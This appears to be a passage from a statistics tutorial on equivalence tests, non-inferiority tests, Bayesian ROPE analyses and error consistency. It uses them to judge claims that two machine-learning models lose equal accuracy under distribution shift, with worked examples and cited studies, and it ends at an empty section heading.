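The standard procedure for testing equivalence is TOST, short for "two one-sided tests". It comes from Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who described it in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987). One test checks whether the difference is above the lower limit of the margin, and the other checks whether it is below the upper limit. If both tests are significant, the data show that the difference is within the margin.

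For a difference in drops and a margin of the same size in both directions, the hypotheses are:

- *Null hypothesis:* the true difference is −margin or lower, or +margin or higher.
- *Alternative hypothesis:* the true difference lies between −margin and +margin.

Each half of the null hypothesis has its own test statistic:

*lower statistic = (observed difference + margin) / standard error*

*upper statistic = (observed difference − margin) / standard error*

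At the 0.05 level, the lower statistic has to be above 1.645 and the upper one below −1.645. (With few observations, a larger number from the *t*-distribution replaces 1.645.)

Suppose a hospital decided before the evaluation that a difference in drops of less than 2 points (20 mistakes per thousand photographs) would not affect its choice of model. The observed difference is 4 points, with a standard error of 2.36 points.

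1. The lower statistic is (4 + 2) / 2.36 = 2.54, which gives p = 0.006. The data rule out that the new method loses at least 2 points less than the baseline.
2. The upper statistic is (4 − 2) / 2.36 = 0.85, which gives p = 0.80. The data do not rule out that the new method loses at least 2 points more.

Equivalence requires both tests to reject, so the result depends on the larger p-value. Here it is 0.80, so the team cannot claim that the drops are equal to within 2 points.

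Running two tests does not double the risk of falsely claiming equivalence. The true difference cannot be both above the upper limit and below the lower one, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true. If the true difference is exactly +2 points, the upper test wrongly rejects about 5% of the time, and also requiring the lower test to reject can only reduce that rate.

TOST gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The upper statistic is below −1.645 exactly when the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors is below the upper margin, and the lower statistic is above 1.645 exactly when the difference minus 1.645 standard errors is above the lower margin. In the invented example, the 90% interval runs from +0.1 to +7.9 points, which extends far beyond the range from −2 to +2. A 90% interval corresponds to a 5% test because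 it leaves out 5% at each end, and a false claim of equivalence can come from only one end.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) analyses a replication of a psychology study. The original study had found that people who had seen organic food judged others' moral failings more harshly. In the replication, which had 184 participants, the two groups' average judgments were 5.25 and 5.22 on a 7-point scale, a non-significant difference. Two one-sided tests with a margin of 0.384 scale points gave p-values of 0.001 and 0.004, so the data ruled out an effect as large as the margin. The non-significant result alone could not rule out an effect of that size.

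*Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* calls TOST the most common method for assessing equivalence between two groups, although more powerful tests exist. Tomek and colleagues provide a free online calculator for authors who do not want to write code.

### Why high power is not enough

When Schuirmann wrote, drug companies commonly declared two products equivalent if an ordinary test was non-significant and its estimated power to detect a difference as large as the margin was at least 80%. Schuirmann showed how badly this rule behaves in a small study with a margin of 20 units:

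| Observed difference | Standard error | Non-significant with 80% power | TOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 6 units | Equivalent | Not shown to be equivalent |
| 10 units | 2 units | Not shown to be equivalent | Equivalent |

In the earlier comparison of 1,370 and 22,000 items, treating a non-significant difference as equivalence passes the less precise study and fails the more precise one. TOST passes only the more precise study.

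The old rule also allows too many false claims of equivalence. If the true difference equals the margin and the test has exactly 80% power to detect it, the test will be non-significant 20% of the time. Schuirmann calculated that the highest rate of false claims was 6% in a small study and 9.6% in a somewhat larger one, and that it approaches 20% as studies grow. Machine-learning test sets are usually large enough for the 20% figure to apply.

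### Four possible results

An author can run an ordinary test and an equivalence test on the same data. Lakens lists the four possible combinations of results. The table illustrates them for a difference in drops, with an equivalence margin of 2 points and the same disagreement rates between the models as in the invented example.

| Items per test set | Observed difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Result | What the author may claim |
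|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | +0.5 | −0.6 to +1.6 | −0.8 to +1.8 | Equivalent, not different | The drops are equal to within 2 points |
| 6,000 | +4.0 | +2.9 to +5.1 | +2.7 to +5.3 | Different, not equivalent | The new method loses more |
| 22,000 | +1.0 | +0.4 to +1.6 | +0.3 to +1.7 | Both | The new method loses more, but by less than 2 points |
| 500 | +4.0 | +0.1 to +7.9 | −0.6 to +8.6 | Neither | The data do not settle the question |

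The last row is the invented example. Anyone who concludes from a non-significant test that two methods "degrade equally" is treating the last row as if it were the first.

The third row shows that a difference can be statistically significant and still small enough for the models to count as equivalent. An author who used only the ordinary test would have to report that the new method "degrades significantly more", although it loses less than 2 extra points.

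In the second row, the whole interval lies above 2 points, so the data show a difference that matters. If the observed difference were 2 points, the 95% interval with 6,000 items would run from 0.7 to 3.3 points. The result would also be "different, not equivalent", but the data would not show whether the difference was large enough to matter.

### Non-inferiority

Many authors may only want to show that a new method holds up no worse than the baseline. They can use a non-inferiority test, which runs only the upper of the two tests. Its null hypothesis is that the new method's drop exceeds the baseline's by at least the margin.

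In the invented example, the new method also fails the non-inferiority test. We can reject the hypothesis that it loses at least 2 points less than the baseline, but a non-inferiority test does not test that hypothesis.

Which test to use depends on the claim. Suppose the new method lost 5 points less than the baseline, with a narrow confidence interval around that difference. It would easily pass a non-inferiority test, which would settle a hospital's concern about robustness. But the result would contradict step 4 of the five-step argument, that the two drops are equal. An author who wants to use equal drops as evidence that the data caused both needs the two-sided equivalence test.

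A non-inferiority test supports only the claim that the new method's drop exceeds the baseline's by less than the margin, so "degrades no more than the baseline" is slightly too strong. With a margin of 2 points, a more accurate sentence is "the new method loses at most 2 points more than the baseline". Setting the margin to zero would remove this allowance, but if the drops were truly equal, the test would then succeed only 5% of the time, however many items the team collected.

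These allowances can add up. If each new method in a series only has to come within 2 points of the one before, the fifth could lose almost 10 points more than the original baseline and still pass every test. Authors can prevent this by testing every method against the same baseline.

### How many items a margin requires

For an equivalence test of a difference in drops, the number of items needed for 80% power is:

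*items per test set = (1.645 + 1.28)² × variance / margin²*

The formula resembles the one for an ordinary test, but 1.645 replaces 1.96 because each of the two tests is one-sided. The 1.28 replaces 0.84 because the estimate can now be either too high or too low to show equivalence. The formula assumes that the true drops are equal.

With the variance from the invented example, 0.279, a margin of 2 points requires about 6,000 items per test set, twelve times as many as the team has. Non-inferiority requires fewer items, while a true difference of half the margin requires about three times as many as equal drops:

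| Margin | Equivalence, drops truly equal | Equivalence, true difference half the margin | Non-inferiority, drops truly equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24,000 | 69,000 | 17,300 |
| 2 points | 6,000 | 17,300 | 4,300 |
| 4 points | 1,500 | 4,300 | 1,080 |
| 8 points | 370 | 1,080 | 270 |

The team could have calculated before the evaluation that 500 items would be too few. With 500 items, the 90% interval is about 7.8 points wide, so it could not fit inside the 4-point range from −2 to +2 even if the observed difference were zero. At these disagreement rates, a team needs about 1,900 items per set to have any chance of showing equivalence within 2 points.

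These figures account only for uncertainty from the choice of test items. If each method's drop varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 18 runs of each are needed to show that the methods themselves are equivalent within 2 points, even with unlimited test items.

### A case with two runs per method

Knopov and Shvai apply the same reasoning to training runs. They examine an earlier study by Knopov that compared two ways of training an image classifier that also estimates how typical each image is of its training data. The score was the average AUC for telling familiar images from those in five other collections. Knopov had trained each method twice:

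| Method | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.6998 | 0.7047 | 0.7022 |
| Adapted | 0.7003 | 0.7155 | 0.7079 |

The averages differ by 0.0056, which is inside the margin of 0.01 that Knopov set because a smaller gain would not justify the extra complexity of the adapted method. But TOST did not show equivalence (p = 0.33), and the 90% interval ran from −0.032 to +0.043, beyond the margin on both sides. With only two runs per method, the interval extends almost five standard errors to each side, instead of the 1.645 that would apply with many runs.

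The failure was almost certain from the start. In a simulation based on the variation between the four runs, a study with two runs per method showed equivalence only about 3% of the time, even though the simulated methods were identical. The required number of runs follows from a formula like the one for items:

*runs per method = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × variance of one run's score / margin²*

For this study, the formula gives about 11 runs per method, and a correction for the small number of runs raises this to 12. That would give 80% power if the methods were identical. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, 12 runs would give only 36% power, and 80% power would take about 42 runs. Narrowing the margin to 0.005 would have a similar effect, requiring 45 runs even if the methods were identical.

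The figure of 12 is very uncertain because it depends on a variance estimated from two runs per method. Knopov and Shvai calculate that the number of runs needed could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to about 430. They recommend running a pilot study of 4 to 6 runs per method, using the formula to calculate how many runs are needed, and then doing a fresh set of runs for the final test.

They then tried this plan on a public collection of 1,000 training runs of one small image classifier, drawing both "methods" from it so that the true difference was zero. The plan showed equivalence in only 60–66% of attempts, short of the intended 80%, because about two thirds of the pilots underestimated the number of runs needed. Planning with a deliberately high variance estimate, the upper end of an 80% confidence bound, raised the success rate to 78–80% but required about 50% more runs.

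Two methods can also have similar averages but differ more on individual collections. On photographs of house numbers, one of the five other collections, the adapted method scored 0.028 higher on average, and on another it scored 0.012 lower. Both differences are larger than the margin, and they partly cancel in the average. Equal average drops over five shifts therefore do not imply equal drops on each shift.

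### Margins applied to larger collections

Knopov and Shvai also compared training choices in two public collections that have more runs. One holds small image classifiers, and the other holds the 25 versions of BERT from the previous section, scored on the language tasks MNLI, RTE and film reviews. Runs in each pair shared a random seed. The differences are in points of accuracy:

| Comparison | Pairs of runs | Difference | 90% interval | Within 1 point? | Within 2 points? |
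|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two update rules, image classifier | 10 | −0.02 | −0.80 to +0.77 | Yes | Yes |
| Two learning rates, MNLI | 25 | +0.40 | +0.28 to +0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| Two learning rates, film reviews | 25 | +0.84 | +0.67 to +1.01 | No | Yes |
| Two learning rates, RTE | 25 | +9.8 | +7.4 to +12.3 | No | No |
| One or two million training steps, RTE | 5 | +4.0 | −1.3 to +9.4 | No | No |

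(The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the network.)

The last two rows have the same verdicts for different reasons. The two learning rates clearly produce different accuracy on RTE, while five pairs of runs are too few to show whether the additional million training steps matter. Reporting only "equivalence not established" would hide this difference, so authors should print the interval next to the verdict.

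On the film reviews, the upper end of the interval exceeds the 1-point margin by 0.01 points, too little to affect anyone's decision. A margin creates a sharp threshold, as 0.05 does for p-values, so the interval is again more informative than the test's pass/fail result.

The collections also show that a typical number of runs is often too few to establish equivalence. Knopov and Shvai repeated the test on every subset of the ten pairs that compared the two update rules. All ten pairs together showed equivalence within 1 point, but only 3% of the three-pair subsets did. On MNLI, where scores vary much less between runs, 67% of the three-pair subsets showed equivalence between the two learning rates.

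RTE is at the opposite extreme, with scores so variable that showing equivalence within 1 point would take 636 runs per method, and even a 5-point margin would take 27. On such a benchmark, an author with an ordinary budget cannot support a claim that two methods are equal.

A few runs often miss rare failures, so an equivalence test can also succeed when the true difference lies outside the margin. Knopov and Shvai therefore advise first inspecting the individual runs for failures.

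### Who chooses the margin

The most common objection to equivalence tests is that the margin is arbitrary. An author could choose a wide margin, or choose one after seeing the data so that the test passes. In the invented example, a margin of 8 points gives a TOST p-value of 0.045. The team could truthfully write that "the drops are statistically equivalent (p < 0.05)" even though the margin is as large as the baseline's entire drop.

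Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, consider the extreme case in which a researcher always sets the margin just beyond the end of the 90% interval farther from zero. For an interval from −0.2 to +0.5, for example, the margin would be 0.51. The test will then show equivalence every time, whatever the true difference. In their simulations, the rate of false claims of equivalence rose with the correlation between the margin and the data, and stayed at or below 5% when the two were independent.

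They conclude that a valid test depends on this independence, and that fixing the margin in advance is only one way to achieve it. Their examples come mostly from drug and device approval:

- **A reasonable margin after the data.** The maker of an inhaled insulin had planned to show that its drug was better than a standard treatment, and failed. It had not set a non-inferiority margin. The FDA's reviewer used the margin of 0.4 percentage points of blood sugar that was standard for insulins. The 95% interval for the difference reached only 0.3, so the FDA accepted that the drug was not inferior.
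- **An unreasonable margin before the data.** Two large trials compared ximelagatran, a drug to prevent strokes, with the established drug warfarin. Both met a margin of 2 percentage points that the researchers had fixed in advance. An FDA advisory committee later judged the margin too generous. It was also worried about liver damage, and the FDA refused approval.

The insulin margin was independent of the data because the field had already agreed on it. The ximelagatran margin was also independent, but it allowed too large a difference. An author can follow every statistical rule and still make an unconvincing claim, because no calculation can show how large a loss is acceptable. Schuirmann assigned that decision to experts in medicine and drug development, not to the statistician.

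Because researchers have an incentive to publish, Campbell and Gustafson suggest that an independent party set the margin and that journals consider default margins. For distribution shift, the maintainers of a benchmark could publish a default margin for each task. A team comparing its method with a baseline on that benchmark would then have no influence over the margin.

The margin should also depend on the size of the baseline's drop. A difference of 4 points may be minor if the baseline loses 40 points, but it is as large as the baseline's entire drop if the baseline loses 4. Schuirmann allowed margins that are a proportion of the reference product's average. An author could similarly claim that the new method's drop is within 25% of the baseline's, which is 2 points in the invented example. The baseline's drop is also an estimate, so the calculation has to include its uncertainty.

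If no practical standard exists for the margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that a study can reliably detect with the resources available. Knopov and Shvai reject this as a general rule and define the margin as the smallest difference that would change a decision. Their position is safer for comparing drops. With 500 items per test set, an equivalence test has 80% power only for margins of about 6.9 points or more. A team that set its margin by what it could detect could therefore call a drop of 14 points equivalent to one of 8, and collecting less data would widen the margin further.

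### Reporting the tightest margin the data support

Instead of choosing a margin, an author can also report the smallest one at which the equivalence test would succeed. This is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval, which is 7.9 points in the invented example.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) uses this approach with eight language models. The study altered the models' internal computation in some trials but not others, then asked the models whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUC for distinguishing the two kinds of trial from the models' answers was about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Ferrara reports that any departure from chance is smaller than 0.15 points on a 100-point scale.

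Reporting the result this way lets readers, rather than the researcher, choose the margin. Readers who consider 1 point negligible and readers who consider 0.2 points negligible can both conclude that the models did no better than chance.

This practice looks a lot like the abuse that Campbell and Gustafson warn about, because the margin comes entirely from the data. Whether it misleads depends on what the team claims. "The data rule out a difference of more than 7.9 points" is accurate and shows readers how little the team knows. If the team instead writes "The drops are equivalent" and puts the 7.9 points in a footnote, it presents the same calculation as a successful test. Campbell and Gustafson cite the statistician Michael Meyners, who considers the tightest margin a useful description of the data, sometimes more useful than a confidence interval.

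The tightest margin a study supports is also hard to replicate. Campbell and Gustafson report the statistician Tie-Hua Ng's warning about testing ever narrower margins and claiming the narrowest that succeeds. This does not raise the rate of false claims, but a second study of the same size would confirm that margin only about half the time. In the invented example, if the true difference is 4 points, a repeat with 500 new items per set would have a 50% chance of supporting a margin of 7.9 points. Authors should treat the tightest margin as a description of one dataset and use a wider one when they plan a follow-up.

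European drug regulators let researchers narrow an equivalence margin after seeing the results, but not widen it. In their example, a trial sets limits of 0.80 to 1.25 for the ratio between two drugs' absorption and finds a 90% confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.15. The researchers may claim equivalence within the narrower range. If the interval had extended down to 0.75, they could not have widened the limits to include it. Campbell and Gustafson point out that this rule gives researchers a reason to start with the widest margin they can defend and shrink it later.

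### Equivalence tests of language models

Some recent work on language models tests equivalence against a fixed margin. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) asked 47 people to rate how far ten models' answers to 62 questions departed from expert reference answers. Two models departed much less than the others. The other eight had average deviations between 77.6% and 80.5%, and an ordinary test found no significant difference among them (p = 0.24).

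With a margin of 5 points, TOST showed equivalence for all 28 pairs of the eight models. With a margin of 3 points, it showed equivalence for 24 pairs, and the four that failed were among the pairs farthest apart.

Testing 28 pairs may require a correction for multiple comparisons. Knopov and Shvai explain that a single claim that all pairs are equivalent needs no correction, because every test must succeed. Picking out individual pairs as equivalent does need one, since some may pass by chance. The claim about all 28 pairs at 5 points is of the first type, and the count of 24 at 3 points is closer to the second.

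Research on AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, offers an example closer to the five-step argument. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose an experiment to test whether an agent's earlier mistakes make it fail later. The agent would continue a task from the same point with its mistakes either left in its record or corrected, and the difference in success rates would be the drop caused by the mistakes. The researchers would then check whether another model's mistakes, or artificial ones, cause the same drop.

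They plan to treat the drops as equal only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within 5 points of zero, and they explicitly reject using a non-significant result for this purpose. They calculate that their design would provide the equivalent of 400 to 550 independent pairs, which is enough to detect differences of about 8 to 10 points but too few for the 5-point margin, which needs about 1,500. An earlier draft put the smallest detectable difference at 4 to 5 points, which they now say does not follow from their formula. They have not run the experiment yet, so they can still add pairs or accept that it will show only which drop is larger.

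## Bayesian measures of practical equality

In the invented example, the equivalence test with a margin of 2 points gave p = 0.80, so the team could not claim that the two drops are equal. A hospital may still want to know how probable it is that they are nearly equal. A Bayesian analysis gives the probability of that hypothesis, whereas a p-value is a probability of data. To do this analysis, the analyst first has to state how plausible each possible difference between the drops was before seeing the data.

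### The region of practical equivalence

The region of practical equivalence, or ROPE, is the range of differences that an analyst treats as zero for practical purposes. It does the same job as the equivalence margin, and the analyst faces the same problem of choosing it. The analysis has three steps:

1. The analyst chooses a prior, which assigns a plausibility to every possible difference. A flat prior treats all differences as equally plausible.
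2. Each plausibility is multiplied by the probability of the observed data if that difference were the true one. Rescaled to add up to 1, the results form the posterior distribution.
3. The analyst adds up the posterior probability below, inside and above the ROPE.

With a flat prior, the posterior for the difference in drops is a bell curve centred on 4 points with a standard deviation of 2.36 points. A ROPE from −2 to +2 points divides it as follows:

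| True difference in drops | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| The new method loses at least 2 points less | 0.6% |
| Practically equal | 19.3% |
| The new method loses at least 2 points more | 80.1% |

The two outer probabilities match the p-values of the two one-sided tests, 0.006 and 0.80. A flat prior and a bell curve always produce this match, but the two kinds of probability mean different things. The p-value of 0.80 is the chance of observing a difference of 4 points or less if the true difference were exactly 2 points. The posterior probability of 80.1% is the chance that the true difference exceeds 2 points, given the data and the flat prior.

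To reach a verdict from these probabilities, analysts often require at least 95% in one of the three areas. Kruschke (2018), in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values*, uses the highest density interval, the shortest interval that holds 95% of the posterior probability. The analyst accepts practical equality if this interval lies wholly inside the ROPE, rejects it if the interval lies wholly outside, and otherwise withholds judgment. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) points out that an undecided result can mean either that the interval is almost inside the ROPE or that it extends far beyond it, and recommends using the probability instead.

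Under a flat prior, both rules are slightly stricter than the equivalence test, which allows up to 5% in each tail, while the 95% rule allows 5% in the two tails combined. With 500 items per test set, the probability of practical equality could not have exceeded 60% even if the observed difference had been zero. A team would need about 2,700 items per set to have any chance of reaching 95%, compared with 1,900 for the equivalence test.

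### The correlated t-test, step by step

Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2017), in *Time for a Change*, urged machine-learning researchers to replace ordinary significance tests with this kind of analysis. Their simplest procedure compares two classifiers on one dataset:

1. Split the data into ten parts. Train both classifiers on nine parts, test them on the tenth, and rotate until every part has served as the test set. Doing this ten times gives 100 differences in accuracy.
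2. Compute the average and the standard deviation of the 100 differences.
3. Correct for overlap. Any two training sets share most of their data, so the 100 differences are not independent. The researchers assume a correlation of 1/10, the share of the data in each test part:

*squared standard error = variance × (1/100 + 0.1/0.9)*

4. Take as the posterior a *t*-distribution with 99 degrees of freedom, centred on the average difference and with this standard error.
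5. Compute the probabilities below, inside and above a ROPE of ±1 percentage point.

The correction for correlation makes the standard error about 3.5 times as large as it would be if the differences were independent. To compare drops, a team would instead use the difference in drops from each round. The assumed correlation would then be too low, because all 100 pairs of models would be tested on the same shifted items.

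One of their examples compares naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with AODE, a refinement of it, on squash-unstored, a squash storage dataset. Naive Bayes scored 5.6 points lower on average, and the conventional test gave p = 0.304. In the Bayesian analysis, the probability that AODE was practically better was 0.788, compared with 0.126 for naive Bayes and 0.086 for practical equivalence. Reading the non-significant result as equality would therefore have meant choosing the least probable of the three possibilities.

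On another dataset, the conventional test gave p = 0.622. The researchers warn that people may misread this as a 62.2% probability that the classifiers perform equally. The posterior probability did not reach 95% in any area, so the researchers drew no conclusion.

They repeated the analysis for all ten pairs of five classifiers on 54 datasets:

| Conventional test | Comparisons | Practically equivalent | Practically different | No decision |
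|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-significant | 341 | 74 | 0 | 267 |
| Significant | 199 | 6 | 142 | 51 |

Only 22% of the non-significant comparisons justified a claim of practical equality. Of these 74 comparisons, 40 came from a single pair, a decision tree and a modified version of the same tree. For the other nine pairs, only 34 of 291 non-significant comparisons, or 12%, justified the claim.

### Paired Bayesian tests for comparing models

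Williams follows Benavoli and colleagues in recommending Bayesian paired tests, and the published version of the review is titled *Use Bayesian Paired Tests with a ROPE*. In one worked example, classifiers judge, second by second, whether a particular mouse is visible in a video of its cage. The test set has 20,343 seconds, but neighbouring seconds are so alike that Williams averaged them within each combination of mouse and video clip, which left 176 observations. The score was the log probability a classifier gave to the correct answer, and the ROPE extended a tenth of the standard deviation of the paired differences on either side of zero.

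The comparison of logistic regression with a small neural network gave p = 0.38 in a conventional paired test. The Bayesian test gave these probabilities:

| Result | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| The neural network is practically better | 0.014 |
| Practically equivalent | 0.660 |
| Logistic regression is practically better | 0.326 |

None of the probabilities reaches 0.95, so Williams concludes neither that the classifiers are equivalent nor that they differ. With 176 observations and this ROPE, the probability of equivalence could not have exceeded about 81% even if the classifiers had tied exactly, so a claim of equivalence would have required more data.

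For right-or-wrong answers, Williams uses a Bayesian version of McNemar's test. Its ROPE counts the models as equivalent if each wins between about 45% and 55% of the items on which they disagree. This is awkward for comparing drops because the same ROPE can mean different accuracy margins on the two test sets. In the invented example, the models disagree on 10% of the original items and 18% of the shifted ones, so the margins would be ±1 point and ±1.8 points. A team can avoid the problem by simulating the posterior for the four joint outcomes on each test set and computing the difference in drops from every draw. In the example, this difference is within 2 points of zero in about 20% of the draws.

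### Bayes factors for "no difference"

Some researchers use a different Bayesian measure to support a null hypothesis. The Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

*Bayes factor = probability of the data if the drops are equal / average probability of the data if they differ*

A value above 1 favours equal drops, and researchers commonly treat 3 or more as support for them. The average in the denominator runs over all the differences that the prior allows, weighted by their plausibility. For a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, gives the formula:

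*Bayes factor = √(1 + k) × exp(−z²k / (2(1 + k)))*

Here *z* is the observed difference divided by its standard error (1.69 in the invented example), and *k* is the squared ratio of the prior's standard deviation to that standard error.

An interval Bayes factor asks instead whether the difference lies inside the ROPE. It is the odds of practical equality after the data divided by the odds before. The table applies both to the invented example:

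| Standard deviation of the prior | Probability of practical equality before the data | After the data | Bayes factor for exactly equal drops | Bayes factor for practically equal drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 95% | 93% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 50% | 39% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 30 points | 5% | 20% | 3.1 | 4.3 |

With the widest prior, the team could report a Bayes factor of 4.3 in favour of practical equality, even though the observed difference is twice the margin and the probability of practical equality is only 20%. The Bayes factor is high because this prior makes differences of 20 or 30 points quite plausible, and those fit the data much worse than a difference near zero does.

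As the prior widens, the posterior probability of practical equality levels off, at 20% here and 19% for a flat prior, while the Bayes factor for exactly equal drops grows without limit. However, a narrow prior can make the posterior probability misleading. The 1-point prior gives 93%, which sounds like strong evidence of equality, but the data lowered the probability from 95%.

Lovric proves that whenever the observed difference is more than one standard error from zero, some priors make the Bayes factor favour a difference and wider ones make it favour no difference. In a study with 5,000 observations and p = 0.05, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect rises from 0.62 to 20.7 as the prior's standard deviation increases from 0.05 to 2.

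Default Bayes factors are most likely to mislead in large studies of small effects. *The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects* (Simonsohn, 2015) applied a common default prior to a Facebook experiment in which seeing pictures of friends who had voted raised voting by 0.39%. The effect was significant (p = 0.02), but the Bayes factor favoured no effect by 35 to 1. *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (Smithson, 2019) adds that the same data can favour the null over a vague alternative while favouring specific small effects over the null, and that this becomes more likely as samples grow.

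In small studies, by contrast, the Bayes factor can make thin data look conclusive. In *Bayes Factors in Ten Recent Psych Science Papers* (2019), Simonsohn found that all ten papers had used a default prior. One of them, with sixteen participants, reported a Bayes factor of 4.2 as support for no effect, though the confidence interval ran from −0.32 to +0.67 standard deviations. Another had a Bayes factor of about 5 and an interval narrow enough to exclude most effects of interest. A reader could not have told from the Bayes factors alone which study was informative.

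### When the methods agree

In *Decisions About Equivalence*, Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues simulated comparisons of two groups with 50 to 500 members each and applied the equivalence test, Kruschke's rule and the interval Bayes factor. The equivalence test and Kruschke's rule never found equivalence in small samples. The Bayes factor found it more often, both correctly and incorrectly. The researchers recommended the Bayes factor, especially for studies that cannot collect much data.

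Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, repeated the simulation after adjusting the Bayesian methods so that each would wrongly find equivalence 5% of the time when the true difference equalled the margin. The methods then had almost identical power, apart from the two one-sided tests in small samples, for which they recommend a more powerful frequentist test. The width of the prior no longer mattered. The adjustment required a Bayes factor threshold between 4 and 196, depending on the sample size, margin and prior. Before the adjustment, the Bayes factor with the usual thresholds of 3 and 10 had wrongly found equivalence more than 60% of the time in some settings, while the rate for Kruschke's rule stayed well below 5%.

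In their reply, *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* (2024), Linde and colleagues argue that this agreement has little bearing on practice, since researchers use the typical thresholds. That is true, but it counts against using the Bayes factor to support a claim that two models degrade equally, because an author making that claim wants to find equivalence and the usual thresholds make a false finding easy. Göppert, Meyen and Franz, in *Comparing Frequentist and Bayesian Hypothesis Tests Using Regions of Decision*, also report that interval Bayes factors are biased towards equivalence, and suggest that Kruschke's rule or its confidence-interval counterpart may be preferable.

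The choice hardly matters when data are plentiful and the true difference is either near zero or far outside the margin. The conclusions differ when data are scarce or the true difference is close to the margin.

### For and against the Bayesian route

The strongest reason to use a posterior distribution is that readers can apply it to their own decisions. Benavoli and colleagues derive their 95% threshold by supposing that a wrong verdict is 20 times as bad as no verdict. If a hospital considered it only 5 times as bad, the threshold would fall to 80%. The invented example would just pass, so the hospital would conclude that the new method loses at least 2 points more, even though the conventional test on the same data was non-significant (p = 0.09).

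Bayesian models can also predict the result on an untested dataset. Williams compared a graph neural network with a language model at recognising natural switches between two languages, using 11 language pairs. For a twelfth pair, the Bayesian model gave a 74% probability that the two would be practically equivalent, 21% that the language model would be practically better and 5% that the graph neural network would. A team with results from several hospitals could similarly estimate the probability that two models' performance drops will be practically equal at the next hospital, although with three or four hospitals the estimate would depend heavily on the prior.

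Defenders of equivalence tests can reply that Benavoli and colleagues compared their method with a weak alternative, the ordinary significance test. Under their prior, a 95% probability of practical equality implies that both one-sided tests are significant, so an equivalence test with the same correction would have identified all 74 of their equivalent pairs. Campbell and Gustafson call arguing for Bayesian or frequentist methods on the basis of performance "tilting at windmills", and say researchers should decide which principle they accept. They see one possible advantage in frequentist equivalence tests, that many fields already use and understand them.

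Part of the dispute concerns only Bayes factors. Andrew Gelman, a Bayesian statistician, told Simonsohn that he agreed completely with the criticism of the default test, but noted that one can do Bayesian inference for a lifetime without computing a Bayes factor. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* (Dienes, 2014) defends Bayes factors as one of three ways, along with power and intervals, to distinguish evidence against a theory from insensitive data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) distinguishes evidence that an effect is exactly zero from evidence that it is too small to matter. An author who writes that two models degrade equally usually needs the second kind of evidence.

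A flat prior adds little to the equivalence test except a new interpretation of its numbers, and an informative prior must be justified. The team in the invented example could justify a prior with a standard deviation of 3 points if earlier comparisons of similar methods under similar shifts had found differences of about that size. Without such evidence, the team should report the posterior probability under several priors, along with the interval.

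## From equal drops to a common cause

Suppose the team in the invented example collects enough data for an equivalence test to show that the two drops are equal to within 2 points. Step 4 of the five-step argument then holds, but step 5, that the new method does not cause its drop, still does not follow.

### The same loss on different photographs

Suppose a new method and a baseline classify 100 photographs of the eye and an altered copy of each. Some copies have a bright reflection, and the others have dark corners. Both models classify the same 90 originals correctly. Each then fails on the copies of the 10 photographs it had already got wrong and on 10 more, so both lose 10 percentage points of accuracy. But the new method's 10 new errors are all on copies with a reflection, and the baseline's are all on copies with dark corners.

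An author could truthfully report equal drops even though the two models share no new errors. Training on photographs with reflections might recover all 10 points for the new method but would not help the baseline. The new method has its own fault, which happens to cause a drop as large as the baseline's.

Counting the new errors that the models share helps show whether their equal drops have a common cause. If each model's 10 new errors fell at random among the 90 photographs, the models would share about 10 × 10 / 90 = 1.1 of them on average. Sharing none or one would be consistent with unrelated faults, while sharing eight would be strong evidence of something in common.

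The count works only if every original item has a shifted copy. When the two test sets contain different items, nobody can tell which errors on the shifted set are new, so an author has to compare all the errors on each set.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree on most items even if their errors are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measured error consistency, which is how much more often two models succeed or fail on the same items than chance would produce:

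*expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)*

*κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two accuracies. The score κ (kappa) is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for models that always succeed and fail together. The four joint outcomes in the invented example are enough to compute it:

| | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | κ | 95% interval |
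|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 90.0% | 83.6% | 0.39 | 0.25 to 0.53 |
| Shifted test set | 82.0% | 69.2% | 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.52 |

For comparison, Geirhos and colleagues found a κ of 0.33 between pairs of people who classified images with misleading textures, and 0.07 between people and a standard image network.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) showed in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two models are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, if it answered the rest independently. They also warn that κ is noisy, with a 95% interval about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. κ cannot be high when the accuracies are far apart. For models with 95% and 70% accuracy, the highest possible value is about 0.22, so a low κ between them does not necessarily mean that they fail for different reasons.

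Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. For example, two sorting programs can produce the same list by different steps. In step 5, then, a κ near zero between two equally accurate models is strong evidence against a common cause, while a high κ is only consistent with one.

### Explanations for equal drops and their controls

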